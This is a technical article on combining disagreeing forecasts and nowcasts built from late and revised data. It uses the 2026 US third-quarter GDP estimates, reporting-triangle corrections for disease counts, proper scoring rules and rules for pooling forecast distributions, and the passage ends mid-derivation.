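# Combining disagreeing forecasts made from incomplete and revised data

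## Forecasts, nowcasts and data that arrive late

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. Economists, epidemiologists and meteorologists all use it. An estimate of a present or very recent value is called a nowcast. Nowcasts are harder to combine because the data are still coming in. Forecasters work from incomplete records that statisticians later revise, and for weeks or months nobody can say which forecaster came closest.

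US economic growth in the third quarter of 2026 is an ordinary case. On 28 October, four weeks after the quarter had ended, no official figure existed. The Atlanta Fed (2026), one of the regional banks of the US central bank, put growth at 3.3% that day with its GDPNow model. The New York Fed's Staff Nowcast stood at 2.7%, and economists surveyed by the data company FactSet expected 3%, according to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*. (All these figures are annual rates, which project one quarter's pace over a year.) The next morning the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles gross domestic product (GDP), published its first figure, 3.4%, in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3%, well above all three estimates.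 Another figure is due on 23 December, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Claims GDP Revision Was 'Three Weeks Late' Despite BEA's Published Schedule* (2026) noted, and annual updates will follow.

### Why the estimates differ

Differences in the age of the data explain little of the gap between the two central bank models. The New York figure dated from 23 October, as the chart in Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026) shows, while the Atlanta figure included Census Bureau releases of 27 and 28 October, the last of which moved GDPNow from 3.4% to 3.3%. On 20 October GDPNow was at 3.5%, so the two models were 0.8 points apart with data of nearly the same age. The newer releases narrowed the gap to 0.6 points.

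The models themselves differ a good deal. GDPNow imitates the official calculation. It forecasts 13 components of GDP separately, fills in monthly data that do not exist yet, and adds the components up, as Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) describes. The New York model works from 35 economic series, among them business surveys and employment counts, and assumes that a few unobserved common factors drive them. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, write this as

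$$y_t = \mu + \iota g_t + \Lambda f_t + e_t$$

where $y_t$ holds the observed series, $\mu$ their fixed averages, $g_t$ a slow trend in growth (which $\iota$ assigns to the output series only), $f_t$ the common factors, $\Lambda$ the strength with which each series responds to them, and $e_t$ whatever is peculiar to each series. A strong retail report therefore enters GDPNow mainly as more consumption, whereas in the New York model it is also evidence about the state of the whole economy. Two such models can read the same release quite differently. On 17 September GDPNow stood at 5.1%, "well above other nowcasts", as Chinn (2026), in *GDPNow Goes Gangbusters*, remarked.

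Forecasters may also have different targets. GDPNow aims at BEA's first figure, which its last value missed by 0.1 points. That value missed the November figure by a full point, and GDPNow's mid-September value of 5.1% was closer. That may well be luck, but it shows that the choice of target can reverse a ranking. Some differences of definition are larger. Chinn compared GDPNow's 5.1% with a survey forecast of 2%, which was for growth from one fourth quarter to the next. Better data would bring estimates of the same target together but would not close a gap of this kind. Anyone combining forecasts has to convert them to a common target first, or the average will not estimate any clearly defined quantity.

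### Vintages, revisions and the final value

A forecast estimates a value that is still in the future when the forecast is issued. A nowcast estimates a value for the present or the very recent past, when the events have happened but the final figure is not yet available. Rieger, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts*, write $x_{t|\tau}$ for an estimate, made at issue time $\tau$, of the value at target time $t$. For GDPNow's last update, $t$ is the quarter from July to September and $\tau$ is 28 October.

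Published data also need two dates. Let $y_{t,s}$ be the figure for period $t$ as it stood on date $s$. The whole dataset as it stood on date $s$ is called a vintage. The revision to the figure between date $s$ and a later date $r$ is $y_{t,r} - y_{t,s}$. For the third quarter of 2026, the revision between October and November was 4.3 − 3.4 = 0.9 points.

Revisions arise largely from reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in the data. Because of this delay, an early official figure is partly a nowcast. In October, BEA worked with partial data and assumptions for the missing months. In November, updated software prices and retail sales raised its estimate of growth, while a new Census survey lowered its estimate of health care spending, IBTimes UK reported.

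BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) puts the average revision to real GDP growth, ignoring its sign, at 0.5 percentage points from the first estimate to the second and 0.6 from the first to the third. In *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024) found an average of 1.2 points from the first estimate to the latest available. Much of the revision comes years later, when BEA adds fuller source data and changes its definitions.

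The final value is the vintage that the evaluator decides to treat as the truth. This is a convention because, as Fixler and colleagues point out, no one ever observes the true value of GDP. Epidemiologists also have to choose a final value. In *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025) studied German counts of COVID-19 hospitalisations and treated the count 40 days after the date in question as final, $y_t = y_{t,t+40}$, although some counts went on changing for months. Those revisions were mostly upward because late reports add patients, whereas GDP is revised in both directions. The choice of final value affects measured accuracy. In a reconstruction for 2006 to 2019, Almuzara and colleagues found that the New York model's last nowcast before each release had a mean squared error of 1.3 against BEA's first estimate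 and 2.1 against the third.

### From several numbers to one distribution

Unlike a single number such as 3.0%, a predictive distribution shows how uncertain a forecast is by assigning a probability to every range of values. Its cumulative form is $F(y) = P(Y \le y)$, the probability that the final value $Y$ is at most $y$. The quantile at level $\alpha$ is the value $q_\alpha$ for which $F(q_\alpha) = \alpha$. The median is $q_{0.5}$, and a central 90% prediction interval runs from $q_{0.05}$ to $q_{0.95}$. Forecasters often publish only a few quantiles. The German teams gave seven, at levels 0.025, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.975.

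The width of the distribution should reflect uncertainty, meaning the spread of the errors one should expect around the forecast, rather than disagreement among the estimates. The three figures of 28 October (2.7, 3.0 and 3.3) have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which measures their disagreement. Past errors suggest that the uncertainty is much larger. The New York model's mean squared error of 2.1 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.45 points. Disagreement can be this much smaller than uncertainty because an error common to all the forecasters leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

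Mint reported that all the forecasts had growth dramatically above the previous quarter's 2.2%. Under a normal distribution centred on 3.0% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the chance that growth was really below 2.2% is 0.4%. With a standard deviation of 1.45 points, it is 29%. Somebody planning a budget would act differently on those two probabilities, but can't tell which to use by looking at the three forecasts.

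For that user, "one uncertainty estimate" means a single predictive distribution for a stated final value, as of a stated date, with probabilities that can be taken at face value. The user can read off the chance of passing any threshold, or an interval at any level, without knowing how the component forecasts were made. Even a crude version would have helped in November, when President Trump called the upward revision a "massive, and purposeful, error". Fixler and colleagues had calculated from past revisions that, if revisions follow a normal distribution, 90% of changes from the first to the second estimate lie between −0.87 and +1.07 points. Added to the October figure of 3.4%, that gives a range of roughly 2.5% to 4.5%. The revised figure was high but within that range.

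### Calibration, coverage and scores

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance happen. For intervals, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the final value. A forecaster's 90% intervals should have coverage of about 90%.

Estimating coverage takes many cases. Quarterly GDP provides only four a year, so ten years of 90% intervals should produce about four misses, and a calibrated forecaster could easily have two or six. Disease forecasters can get more cases by pooling locations. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater, computes coverage on a given date as the proportion of locations whose interval contained the actual value. However, results from locations hit by the same wave on the same date are far from independent.

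Coverage also doesn't measure the size of a miss. In the second quarter of 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the New York model's reconstructed final nowcast was −36.4%, with a 68% band only 2.8 points wide. BEA's first estimate was −32.9%. This counts as one miss, just as a miss by a tenth of a point would. A forecaster can also match a 90% coverage target exactly with useless intervals, by making nine out of ten extremely wide and the tenth extremely narrow.

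Scoring rules deal with both problems by giving each forecast a number once the final value is known. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Lower scores are better in the versions below.

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability density $f$ that the forecast assigned to the value $y$ that occurred:

$$\text{LogS}(f, y) = -\log f(y)$$

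It needs the full density, which is awkward where forecasters submit only quantiles or intervals. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, therefore set out an alternative for COVID-19 forecasts, the weighted interval score. Its building block is the interval score. For a central $(1-\alpha)$ interval with lower end $l$ and upper end $u$,

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbb{1}(y < l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbb{1}(y > u)$$

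where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words: the width of the interval, plus a penalty in proportion to the distance by which the value fell outside.

The factor $2/\alpha$ makes the score proper. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end $u$ of the interval by a small amount $d$. The width always grows by $d$, and the penalty shrinks by $2d/\alpha$ whenever the value lies above the interval. The two effects balance on average when the probability of a value above $u$ is $\alpha/2$, which is the probability an honest interval leaves above its upper end.

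For example, a 90% interval from 2.5 to 3.5, about what the spread of the three growth estimates would suggest, has an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a penalty factor of 20. If the final value is 3.4, the score is the interval's width, 1.0. If the final value is 4.3, it lies 0.8 above the interval and the score is 1.0 + 20 × 0.8 = 17.0.

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ such intervals with the median $m$:

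$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

*COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) also uses the same weights, $\alpha_k/2$ for each interval and ½ for the median. With the median alone, the WIS is the absolute error. With many intervals, it approaches the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure of the distance between a full distribution and the outcome. The WIS can be split into a part for interval width and parts for predicting too high and too low. Because its size depends on the units of the data, Amaral and colleagues report a relative WIS, which is a model's average score divided by that of a naive baseline that ignores reporting delays.

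The table compares all these scores for the two normal distributions above, both centred on 3.0. The WIS uses the German teams' seven quantile levels.

| Standard deviation | 90% interval | Value taken as final | Interval score | WIS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| 1.45 | 0.6 to 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 0.34 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 4.3 | 17.0 | 1.02 | 9.1 |
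| 1.45 | 0.6 to 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 0.56 | 1.7 |

The narrow distribution scores better than the wide one on every measure if BEA's October figure is taken as the truth, but worse on all of them if the November figure is used. Its penalty in the November case is largest under the logarithmic score, because for a normal distribution that score grows with the square of the error, while the WIS grows only in proportion to the error once the value lies outside all the intervals. One quarter is not enough to show which width was right, so evaluators average scores over many cases, using the same kind of final value for each.

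A combined forecast goes through six steps, though not every team takes all of them or keeps to this order:

1. Complete the data, by estimating what late reports will add to or change in the recent figures.
2. Merge the component forecasts into one distribution for one agreed final value.
3. Weight the components, equally or by past performance.
4. Update the result as new data and new forecasts come in.
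5. Set the width, so that intervals have the coverage they claim.
6. Check the result against the final values, with coverage and a proper score.

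## Making a nowcast from incomplete and revised data

Forecasters complete the data differently depending on what is missing. Late reports of events, such as hospital admissions or insurance claims, usually follow a pattern that a forecaster can learn from earlier dates. Revisions to economic figures follow a pattern in only some series.

### The reporting triangle

Every event in a count has two dates, the date it happened and the date it reached the database. De Nicola, Schneble and colleagues (2020) give an example from Germany's COVID-19 register in *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay*. On 25 September 2020, the register listed three infections for 22 September among women aged 60 to 79 in Munich. A day later, it listed six for the same date. The public file held only current totals, so the team had to save a copy every day to measure reporting delays.

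Forecasters arrange such data in a table with a row for each event date and a column for each delay. The invented table below is an example from the evening of day 6, assuming that no report takes longer than three days.

| Event date | Same day | 1 day late | 2 days late | 3 days late | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 33 | 16 | 5 | 6 | 60 |
| Day 2 | 34 | 22 | 8 | 6 | 70 |
| Day 3 | 36 | 20 | 6 | 8 | 70 |
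| Day 4 | 29 | 18 | 7 | – | 54 |
| Day 5 | 38 | 26 | – | – | 64 |
| Day 6 | 40 | – | – | – | 40 |

This layout is called a reporting triangle because its bottom right corner is empty. The recent rows are unfinished, which makes the totals seem to fall from 70 on day 3 to 40 on day 6. Similarly, the raw death counts for Brazil in November 2020 made the COVID-19 epidemic seem to be shrinking, but Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian Process Nowcasting*, found from the completed records that it had been growing.

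Let $n_{t,d}$ be the number of events from date $t$ that arrive $d$ days late. The figure for date $t$ in the vintage of date $s$ is the sum of the cells filled by then:

$$y_{t,s} = \sum_{d=0}^{s-t} n_{t,d}$$

To complete a row, the forecaster needs the share of events that usually arrive within a given delay. Complete rows give one estimate. On days 1 to 3, 103 of 200 events arrived on the day they happened, or 51.5%. But this ignores days 4 and 5, which hold the newest information about delays. The chain ladder method, which comes from insurance, uses them by taking one delay at a time. For each delay $x$ it takes all the rows that already have a figure for that delay and computes

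$$r_x = \frac{\text{events with a delay of at most } x-1}{\text{events with a delay of at most } x}$$

In the table, $r_3$ = 180/200 = 0.9 from days 1 to 3, $r_2$ = 208/234 = 0.889 from days 1 to 4, and $r_1$ = 170/272 = 0.625 from days 1 to 5. With a maximum delay of $D$, the share that arrives within $d$ days is the product of the remaining ratios, and the nowcast divides the count so far by that share:

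$$F_d = r_{d+1} \times r_{d+2} \times \dots \times r_D, \qquad \hat{y}_t = \frac{y_{t,s}}{F_{s-t}}$$

This gives shares of 50% on the same day, 80% after one day and 90% after two. The nowcasts are 40/0.5 = 80 for day 6, 64/0.8 = 80 for day 5 and 54/0.9 = 60 for day 4. They show a rise since day 3, although the incomplete counts showed a fall.

*Nowcast-It* (Tariq, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product of ratios in software for outbreaks, and traces it to Taylor's work on insurance claims in the 1980s and a 1994 paper by Lawless. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that also fills in the individual cells, as a benchmark for more complicated models. Of the 80 events expected for day 6, 30% should arrive one day late, so the forecaster expects 24 new reports tomorrow and can soon check whether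 the shares still hold.

The arithmetic works for anything with an event date and a report date, including AI incidents that become public late.

### Sources of error in a completed count

The estimate of 80 depends on the share being 50%. If the true share could be from 40% to 60%, the final count could be from 40/0.6 ≈ 67 to 40/0.4 = 100. The range extends further above 80 than below it because we divide by the share.

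Small counts add error even when the share is exactly right. If each of $N$ events independently has a probability $F$ of arriving in time, the nowcast has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{N\,\frac{1-F}{F}}$$

With $F$ = 0.5, that is about 9 for 80 events, or 11% of the total, and about 2.8 for 8 events, or 35%. If no reports have arrived yet, dividing by the share always gives zero, so Johnson and colleagues add a correction for that case. Forecasters with few events can also use the delay pattern of a larger group, provided it fits their own data. When Johnson and colleagues applied national delays to German children under five, whose hospitalisations appeared in the data faster than average, the weighted interval score more than doubled.

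A changing delay distribution is harder to deal with. *Nowcast-It* and most other methods estimate the shares from past dates, and those shares may differ from today's. According to *Modelling the occurrence and reporting dynamics of weather-related home insurance claims* (2026), about a third of home insurance claims for weather damage on a Tuesday normally come in on the same day. On Tuesday 4 June 2019 hardly any did, because a hailstorm struck late in the evening. If an insurer had tripled that day's claims, its estimate would have been far too low. The count alone does not reveal such a problem, because 40 reports can come from 80 events at a share of 50% or 100 events at a share of 40%. Only later reports, or knowledge from outside the table, can show which is right.

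Outside knowledge helped in nowcasting England's 2022 outbreak of mpox, a viral disease. From 30 June, laboratories took an extra day to process each test. Overton, Abbott and colleagues (2023) learned of the change from the people who handled the data. In *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England*, they added a day to all the earlier delays to make them comparable with the later ones. They had no similar fix for cases whose date of first symptoms was never recorded. As the outbreak grew, questionnaires became optional, and the share of cases with this date fell from over 90% to around 50%. A nowcast estimates what will eventually be in the database, so it leaves out cases that never get a date.

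When nobody announces a change, forecasters estimate the shares from a recent window of dates. For Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where conflict disrupted reporting, Tariq and colleagues treated delays as stable for only about six to eight weeks at a time. Short windows adapt faster but contain fewer reports. Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) compared several teams' nowcasts of German hospital counts in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*. On the same data, Johnson and colleagues found that halving the training period made scores 8% worse and doubling it made them 6% better. That result probably depends on how stable the delays were. Delays can also differ by place and type of event, as *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) found for a database of armed conflicts. A single delay pattern for the whole database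 would then be wrong nearly everywhere.

A newer approach lets the shares depend on such circumstances. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens, 2025) models the number of events and the delay probabilities separately, each with its own predictors, such as region or day of the week. The algorithm fills the empty cells with expected values, refits both models to the completed table, and repeats. On Argentine COVID-19 cases, boosted decision trees did this better than neural networks or conventional regression. Such a model can account for slower reporting on Sundays, but it can't account for an evening storm unless somebody supplies hourly weather data.

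The maximum delay is also a choice. De Nicola and colleagues set it at seven days for German infections, whereas in Brazil it took ten weeks for 90% of deaths to appear. If a tenth of all events arrive after the cut-off, a nowcast of 80 that is right for the count at the cut-off will be too low for the full count, which will be about 89. Testing the nowcast against the count at the cut-off would not show this error. But with a very long maximum, the forecaster needs older data to estimate the shares.

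To turn the estimate into a distribution, Johnson and colleagues rerun the nowcast for many past dates and compare the predicted number of late reports with the number that arrived. They use this comparison to fit a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than a Poisson distribution, and then add the reports already received. The interval for day 6 therefore can't go below the 40 reports already in. Its width reflects the errors in past nowcasts, including those caused by changes in delay, but doesn't account for new kinds of change.

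### Indicators that arrive on different dates

Before the first official GDP figure is published, nowcasters rely on related monthly series because there is no partial count of GDP to scale up. These series end at different points. A business survey published in September may already cover September, while the latest industrial production figure is for August. Economists call this uneven end of the dataset the ragged edge. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) uses about 200 monthly US series, which came out in 35 releases a month. Cutting them all off at the last month they have in common would discard the most recent data.

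A bridge equation links one or a few monthly indicators to quarterly growth:

$$y_q = \alpha + \beta x_q + e_q$$

where $y_q$ is GDP growth in quarter $q$, $x_q$ the quarterly average of the indicator, and $e_q$ the error. If retail sales are out for July and August but not for September, the forecaster first predicts September, usually from the past of the series itself, and then applies the equation. GDPNow uses bridge equations for the components of GDP.

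With 200 indicators, an ordinary regression would have too many coefficients to estimate from a few decades of quarters. A dynamic factor model therefore summarises the indicators in a few common factors, as the New York Fed's model does, and relates GDP to those. Giannone and colleagues estimate the links between indicators and factors from the part of the dataset without gaps. They then run a Kalman smoother, an algorithm that estimates unobserved quantities from noisy series, over the whole dataset, ragged edge included. They treat a missing figure as one with infinite error variance. For a single indicator that moves one for one with a factor, the weight on the new figure is

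$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F^2 + \psi}$$

where $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of the factor around its predicted value and $\psi$ the variance of whatever is peculiar to the indicator. As $\psi$ goes to infinity the weight goes to zero, and the estimate falls back on what the model predicted before. Each release then replaces an infinite variance with a finite one, so the nowcast moves and, revisions aside, its uncertainty shrinks.

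Revisions to the indicators matter less when a factor model uses many series, because errors peculiar to each series largely average out. Giannone and colleagues point out that this holds only if the revision errors are weakly correlated across series. If one late survey changes 30 series in the same direction, the factor moves with them.

### News and noise

After the first official figure appears, the forecaster has to decide how far to trust it. Clements and Galvão (2019) report in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* that in its first estimate of GDP, BEA extrapolates about 25% of the components from trends, compared with 23% in the second and 13% in the third. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) counts an average of 10.3 revisions to each observation of real GDP and 12.9 to each observation of US payroll employment.

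Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, described two extreme kinds of revision. Write $a$ for the first release and $b$ for the final value. If revisions are news,

$$b = a + v, \qquad \text{Cov}(a, v) = 0$$

The agency has already made the best use of its information, and the revision $v$ reflects data that arrived later. Nobody can predict $v$ from the first release. If revisions are noise,

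$$a = b + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{Cov}(b, \varepsilon) = 0$$

Here the first release is the truth plus a measurement error $\varepsilon$, for example from a small sample. An unusually high first release is then probably too high, and the forecaster should shrink it towards the average $\mu$. If all the variables are normally distributed,

$$E(b \mid a) = \mu + \gamma\,(a - \mu), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{Var}(b \mid a) = \gamma\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

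The weight $\gamma$ has the same form as the weight on an indicator in the factor model. Clements and Galvão shrink towards a model's forecast for the quarter instead of towards a fixed average, which is better when growth is persistent. If revisions are news, the best estimate is $a$ itself, with variance $\sigma_v^2$.

For example, BEA published a growth figure of 3.4% in October 2026. If final growth figures average 2.4% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and revisions have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then $\gamma$ = 4/(4 + 2.25) = 0.64.

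| | If revisions are news | If revisions are noise |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the final value | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Standard deviation around it | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 90% interval | 0.9% to 5.9% | 1.1% to 5.0% |
| Standard deviation of first releases | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Revisions of the same typical size thus lead to different estimates and different widths. The bottom row suggests a way to test whether revisions are news or noise. First releases vary less than final values if revisions are news, because a good forecast varies less than what it predicts, and they vary more if revisions are noise.

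Mankiw and Shapiro applied this test to US gross national product, the headline measure at the time, for 1975 to 1982. The standard deviation of nominal growth rose from about 4 points in the earliest estimates to 5.7 in the final ones. Early estimates did not predict the revisions between the first published estimate and the final one, and neither did interest rates or share prices. Both results suggest that the revisions were news, but such revisions can still be large. When the first published estimate showed no real growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would exceed 2%. Mankiw and Shapiro warned that their sample had only 29 quarters, so the test could have missed a moderate pattern.

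Other series behave differently. The usual test for news regresses past revisions on first releases, and a slope other than zero rules out pure news. Regressing the revisions on final values tests for noise in the same way. Clements and Galvão report an application of these tests to 25 US series. Revisions looked like news in nine series and like noise in seven, while the other nine fitted neither description clearly.

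A forecaster does not have to choose one of the extremes. In the noise column above, the regression of revisions on first releases would have a slope of −(1 − 0.64) = −0.36, and using that slope to predict the revision gives exactly the shrunken estimate of 3.0%. Under news the slope is zero and the estimate stays at 3.4%. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, builds on such a regression to turn a point forecast $m$ of the first release into a distribution for a later figure. The starting point is an identity,

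$$b = m + E + D$$

where $E = a - m$ is the error against the first release and $D = b - a$ the revision. The method goes through the first releases that past errors make plausible, predicts a revision for each, and weights the results by their probability. It can learn about revisions from decades in which nobody recorded a forecast. For one US measure of consumer prices there were typically 258 past revisions to learn from, but only 49 for which a matching forecast existed. Across four inflation series, a version that gave recent data more weight covered 124 of 134 outcomes. So did a more elaborate model of successive releases, but Kuang's intervals were about a third narrower.

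The identity also shows how to adjust an interval for revisions:

$$\text{Var}(b - m) = \text{Var}(E) + \text{Var}(D) + 2\,\text{Cov}(E, D)$$

Under news, $E$ and $D$ are uncorrelated, so the variance of the revision adds to the variance of the forecast error. Under noise, a measurement error that raises the first release raises $E$ and lowers $D$ by the same amount. If the forecast is unrelated to that error, $\text{Cov}(E, D) = -\text{Var}(D)$ and the total variance is $\text{Var}(E) - \text{Var}(D)$, so the forecast is closer to the final value than its record against first releases suggests. The New York Fed model's mean squared error was higher against BEA's third estimate than against its first, as expected if GDP revisions are mostly news. The correlation between the two errors can greatly affect the total variance. In Kuang's illustration, where each error has a variance of 1, raising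 the correlation from −0.1 to 0.8 doubles the total from 1.8 to 3.6.

Forecasters also commonly get interval widths wrong by fitting a model to the latest vintage, in which most figures have gone through years of revision, and then feeding it the newest, barely revised ones. Clements and Galvão show that intervals for the next first release are then too wide if revisions are news and too narrow if they are noise. Forecasters can correct this by fitting the model to past figures as they stood when they were equally new, which requires an archive of old vintages.

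### Why two nowcasts of the same data differ

Forecasters can get different nowcasts for day 6 from the small triangle above without making a mistake. The chain ladder gives 80. Using only the complete rows, with their share of 51.5%, gives 78. A forecaster who suspects that delays are changing might compute each ratio from only the most recent row, which gives a share of 46% and a nowcast of 87.

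Full models involve more such choices. In *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases*, Stoner, Economou and Halliday (2020) note that some models predict the missing cells and add them up, while others also model the total for each date, with its own trend. Modelling the total pulls an unusual estimate for the last day towards those for the days before it. On English norovirus data, Johnson and colleagues found that a UK Health Security Agency model with smooth curves and weekday effects gave narrower and better nowcasts than their own benchmark. GDP forecasters' methods differ at least as much. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) lists an index of economic news at the St. Louis Fed, in addition to the bridge equations in Atlanta and the factor model in New York. All three start from public monthly releases.

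Some errors are the same whatever the method. Suppose that the share of day 6 events that have arrived is really $p$, and that forecaster $i$ believes it is $\hat{p}_i$. The count so far is $p\,y$, where $y$ is the final value, so

$$\hat{y}_i = \frac{p\,y}{\hat{p}_i}, \qquad \frac{\hat{y}_1}{\hat{y}_2} = \frac{\hat{p}_2}{\hat{p}_1}$$

The true share affects every nowcast but not the differences between them. If reporting was slow that day and $p$ was 40%, the final count will be 100. All three nowcasts are then too low by 13 to 22, although they lie within 9 of each other. A model that relies more on the trend of earlier days would be less affected by that one slow day, but it takes the trend from the same triangle. Other errors are shared only because teams make the same choice out of habit, such as when two teams both set the maximum delay too short, and a team can avoid those by choosing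 differently.

For GDP, the unavoidable shared error is the revision to the target. Forecaster $i$'s error against the final value is

$$b - m_i = (a - m_i) + (b - a)$$

and the last term is identical for everyone. For the third quarter of 2026, the three estimates of 28 October missed the November figure by 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 points, and BEA's own revision accounts for 0.9 points of each miss. Averaging the estimates leaves an error of 1.3 points, which still contains the full 0.9.

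## Rules for merging several distributions into one

A forecaster can combine three point estimates by averaging them. To combine three distributions, the forecaster can average their probabilities, average their quantiles, or multiply their densities. These methods often produce distributions with similar centres but very different widths.

Suppose three nowcasters each give a normal distribution for last quarter's growth, with means of 1%, 2% and 3% and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2 percentage points. In the formulas below, forecaster $i$ of $n$ has cumulative distribution $F_i$, density $f_i$, mean $m_i$, standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and weight $w_i$. The weights add up to 1 and can differ, but the examples all use equal weights.

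### Averaging probabilities

The linear pool averages the probabilities that the components give to each outcome:

$$F_{LP}(y) = \sum_i w_i F_i(y), \qquad f_{LP}(y) = \sum_i w_i f_i(y)$$

The three nowcasts put the chance of growth above 4% at 0.1%, 2.3% and 30.9%, and the linear pool averages these to 11.1%. The linear pool is the most common merging rule. Knüppel and Krüger (2021) mention in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* that the Philadelphia Fed uses it to publish one distribution from its Survey of Professional Forecasters.

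A draw from the pool is the same as picking a forecaster at random, with probability $w_i$, and then drawing from that forecaster's distribution. This makes the variance easy to derive. The expected square of a draw from forecaster $i$ is $\sigma_i^2 + m_i^2$. Averaging over forecasters and subtracting the square of the pool's mean, $\bar{m} = \sum_i w_i m_i$, gives

$$\text{Var}_{LP} = \sum_i w_i(\sigma_i^2 + m_i^2) - \bar{m}^2 = \sum_i w_i \sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2$$

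The first term on the right is the average component variance and the second is the disagreement. In the example they are (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2 and (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The pool has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2 + 0.67 = 2.67, so its standard deviation is 1.63.

### Averaging quantiles

Quantile averaging takes each level $\alpha$ in turn and averages the components' quantiles at that level:

$$q_\alpha = \sum_i w_i\, q_{\alpha,i}$$

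On a graph of the cumulative distributions, the linear pool averages the curves vertically, and quantile averaging averages them horizontally. Busetti, in *Quantile aggregation of density forecasts*, traces the idea to S. B. Vincent in 1912, and some authors call the result a Vincent average. If all the components are normal, the result is also normal, and its mean and standard deviation are the averages of theirs. In the example, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33.

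The distance between the nowcasts does not affect this width. With means of −10, 2 and 14 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the standard deviation would still be 1.33.

Quantile averaging is convenient when forecasters submit only quantiles. In the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which collected projections from several teams, each team submitted 23 of them. To average probabilities, as the linear pool does, the organisers had to interpolate between the quantiles and assume that no outcome could fall outside the 1% and 99% quantiles, according to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023). Averaging the quantiles requires neither step, but the result depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Medians of 100 and 400 average to 250, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 200. The linear pool gives the same distribution on either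 scale.

A forecaster can take the median of the components' quantiles at each level instead of the mean. In the example, the second nowcast supplies the median at most levels, so the result mostly follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. In part of the lower tail, the median comes from the wide third nowcast instead. At the 5% level, for example, the three quantiles are −0.64, 0.36 and −0.29, so the median is the third nowcast's −0.29. The combined distribution has a standard deviation of 1.15. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* that taking the median of the probabilities at each value gives the same distribution in most cases.

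### Multiplying densities

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean of the densities, rescaled so that the total probability is 1:

$$f_{LogP}(y) = \frac{\prod_i f_i(y)^{w_i}}{\int \prod_i f_i(u)^{w_i}\,du}$$

For normal components the result is again normal, with

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad m = \sigma^2 \sum_i \frac{w_i m_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The precision of a forecast is $1/\sigma_i^2$. The nowcasts have precisions of 1, 1 and 0.25, which average 0.75, so the pool's standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{0.75}$ = 1.15. Its mean is 1.67 because the vague third nowcast has a quarter of the influence of each of the others.

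Under geometric averaging, a single forecaster can veto an outcome, since a density of zero in one component makes the whole product zero. If everyone updates on the same evidence by multiplying their density by the same likelihood, pooling before or after the update gives the same answer. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, mentions this property, called external Bayesianity, as one of the arguments for geometric averaging.

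Multiplying the densities without the exponents $w_i$ treats each forecast as independent evidence:

$$f(y) \propto \prod_i f_i(y)$$

The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose forecaster $i$ has evidence $x_i$, and these pieces of evidence are independent once the final value $y$ is given. Then

$$p(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \propto p(y) \prod_i p(x_i \mid y)$$

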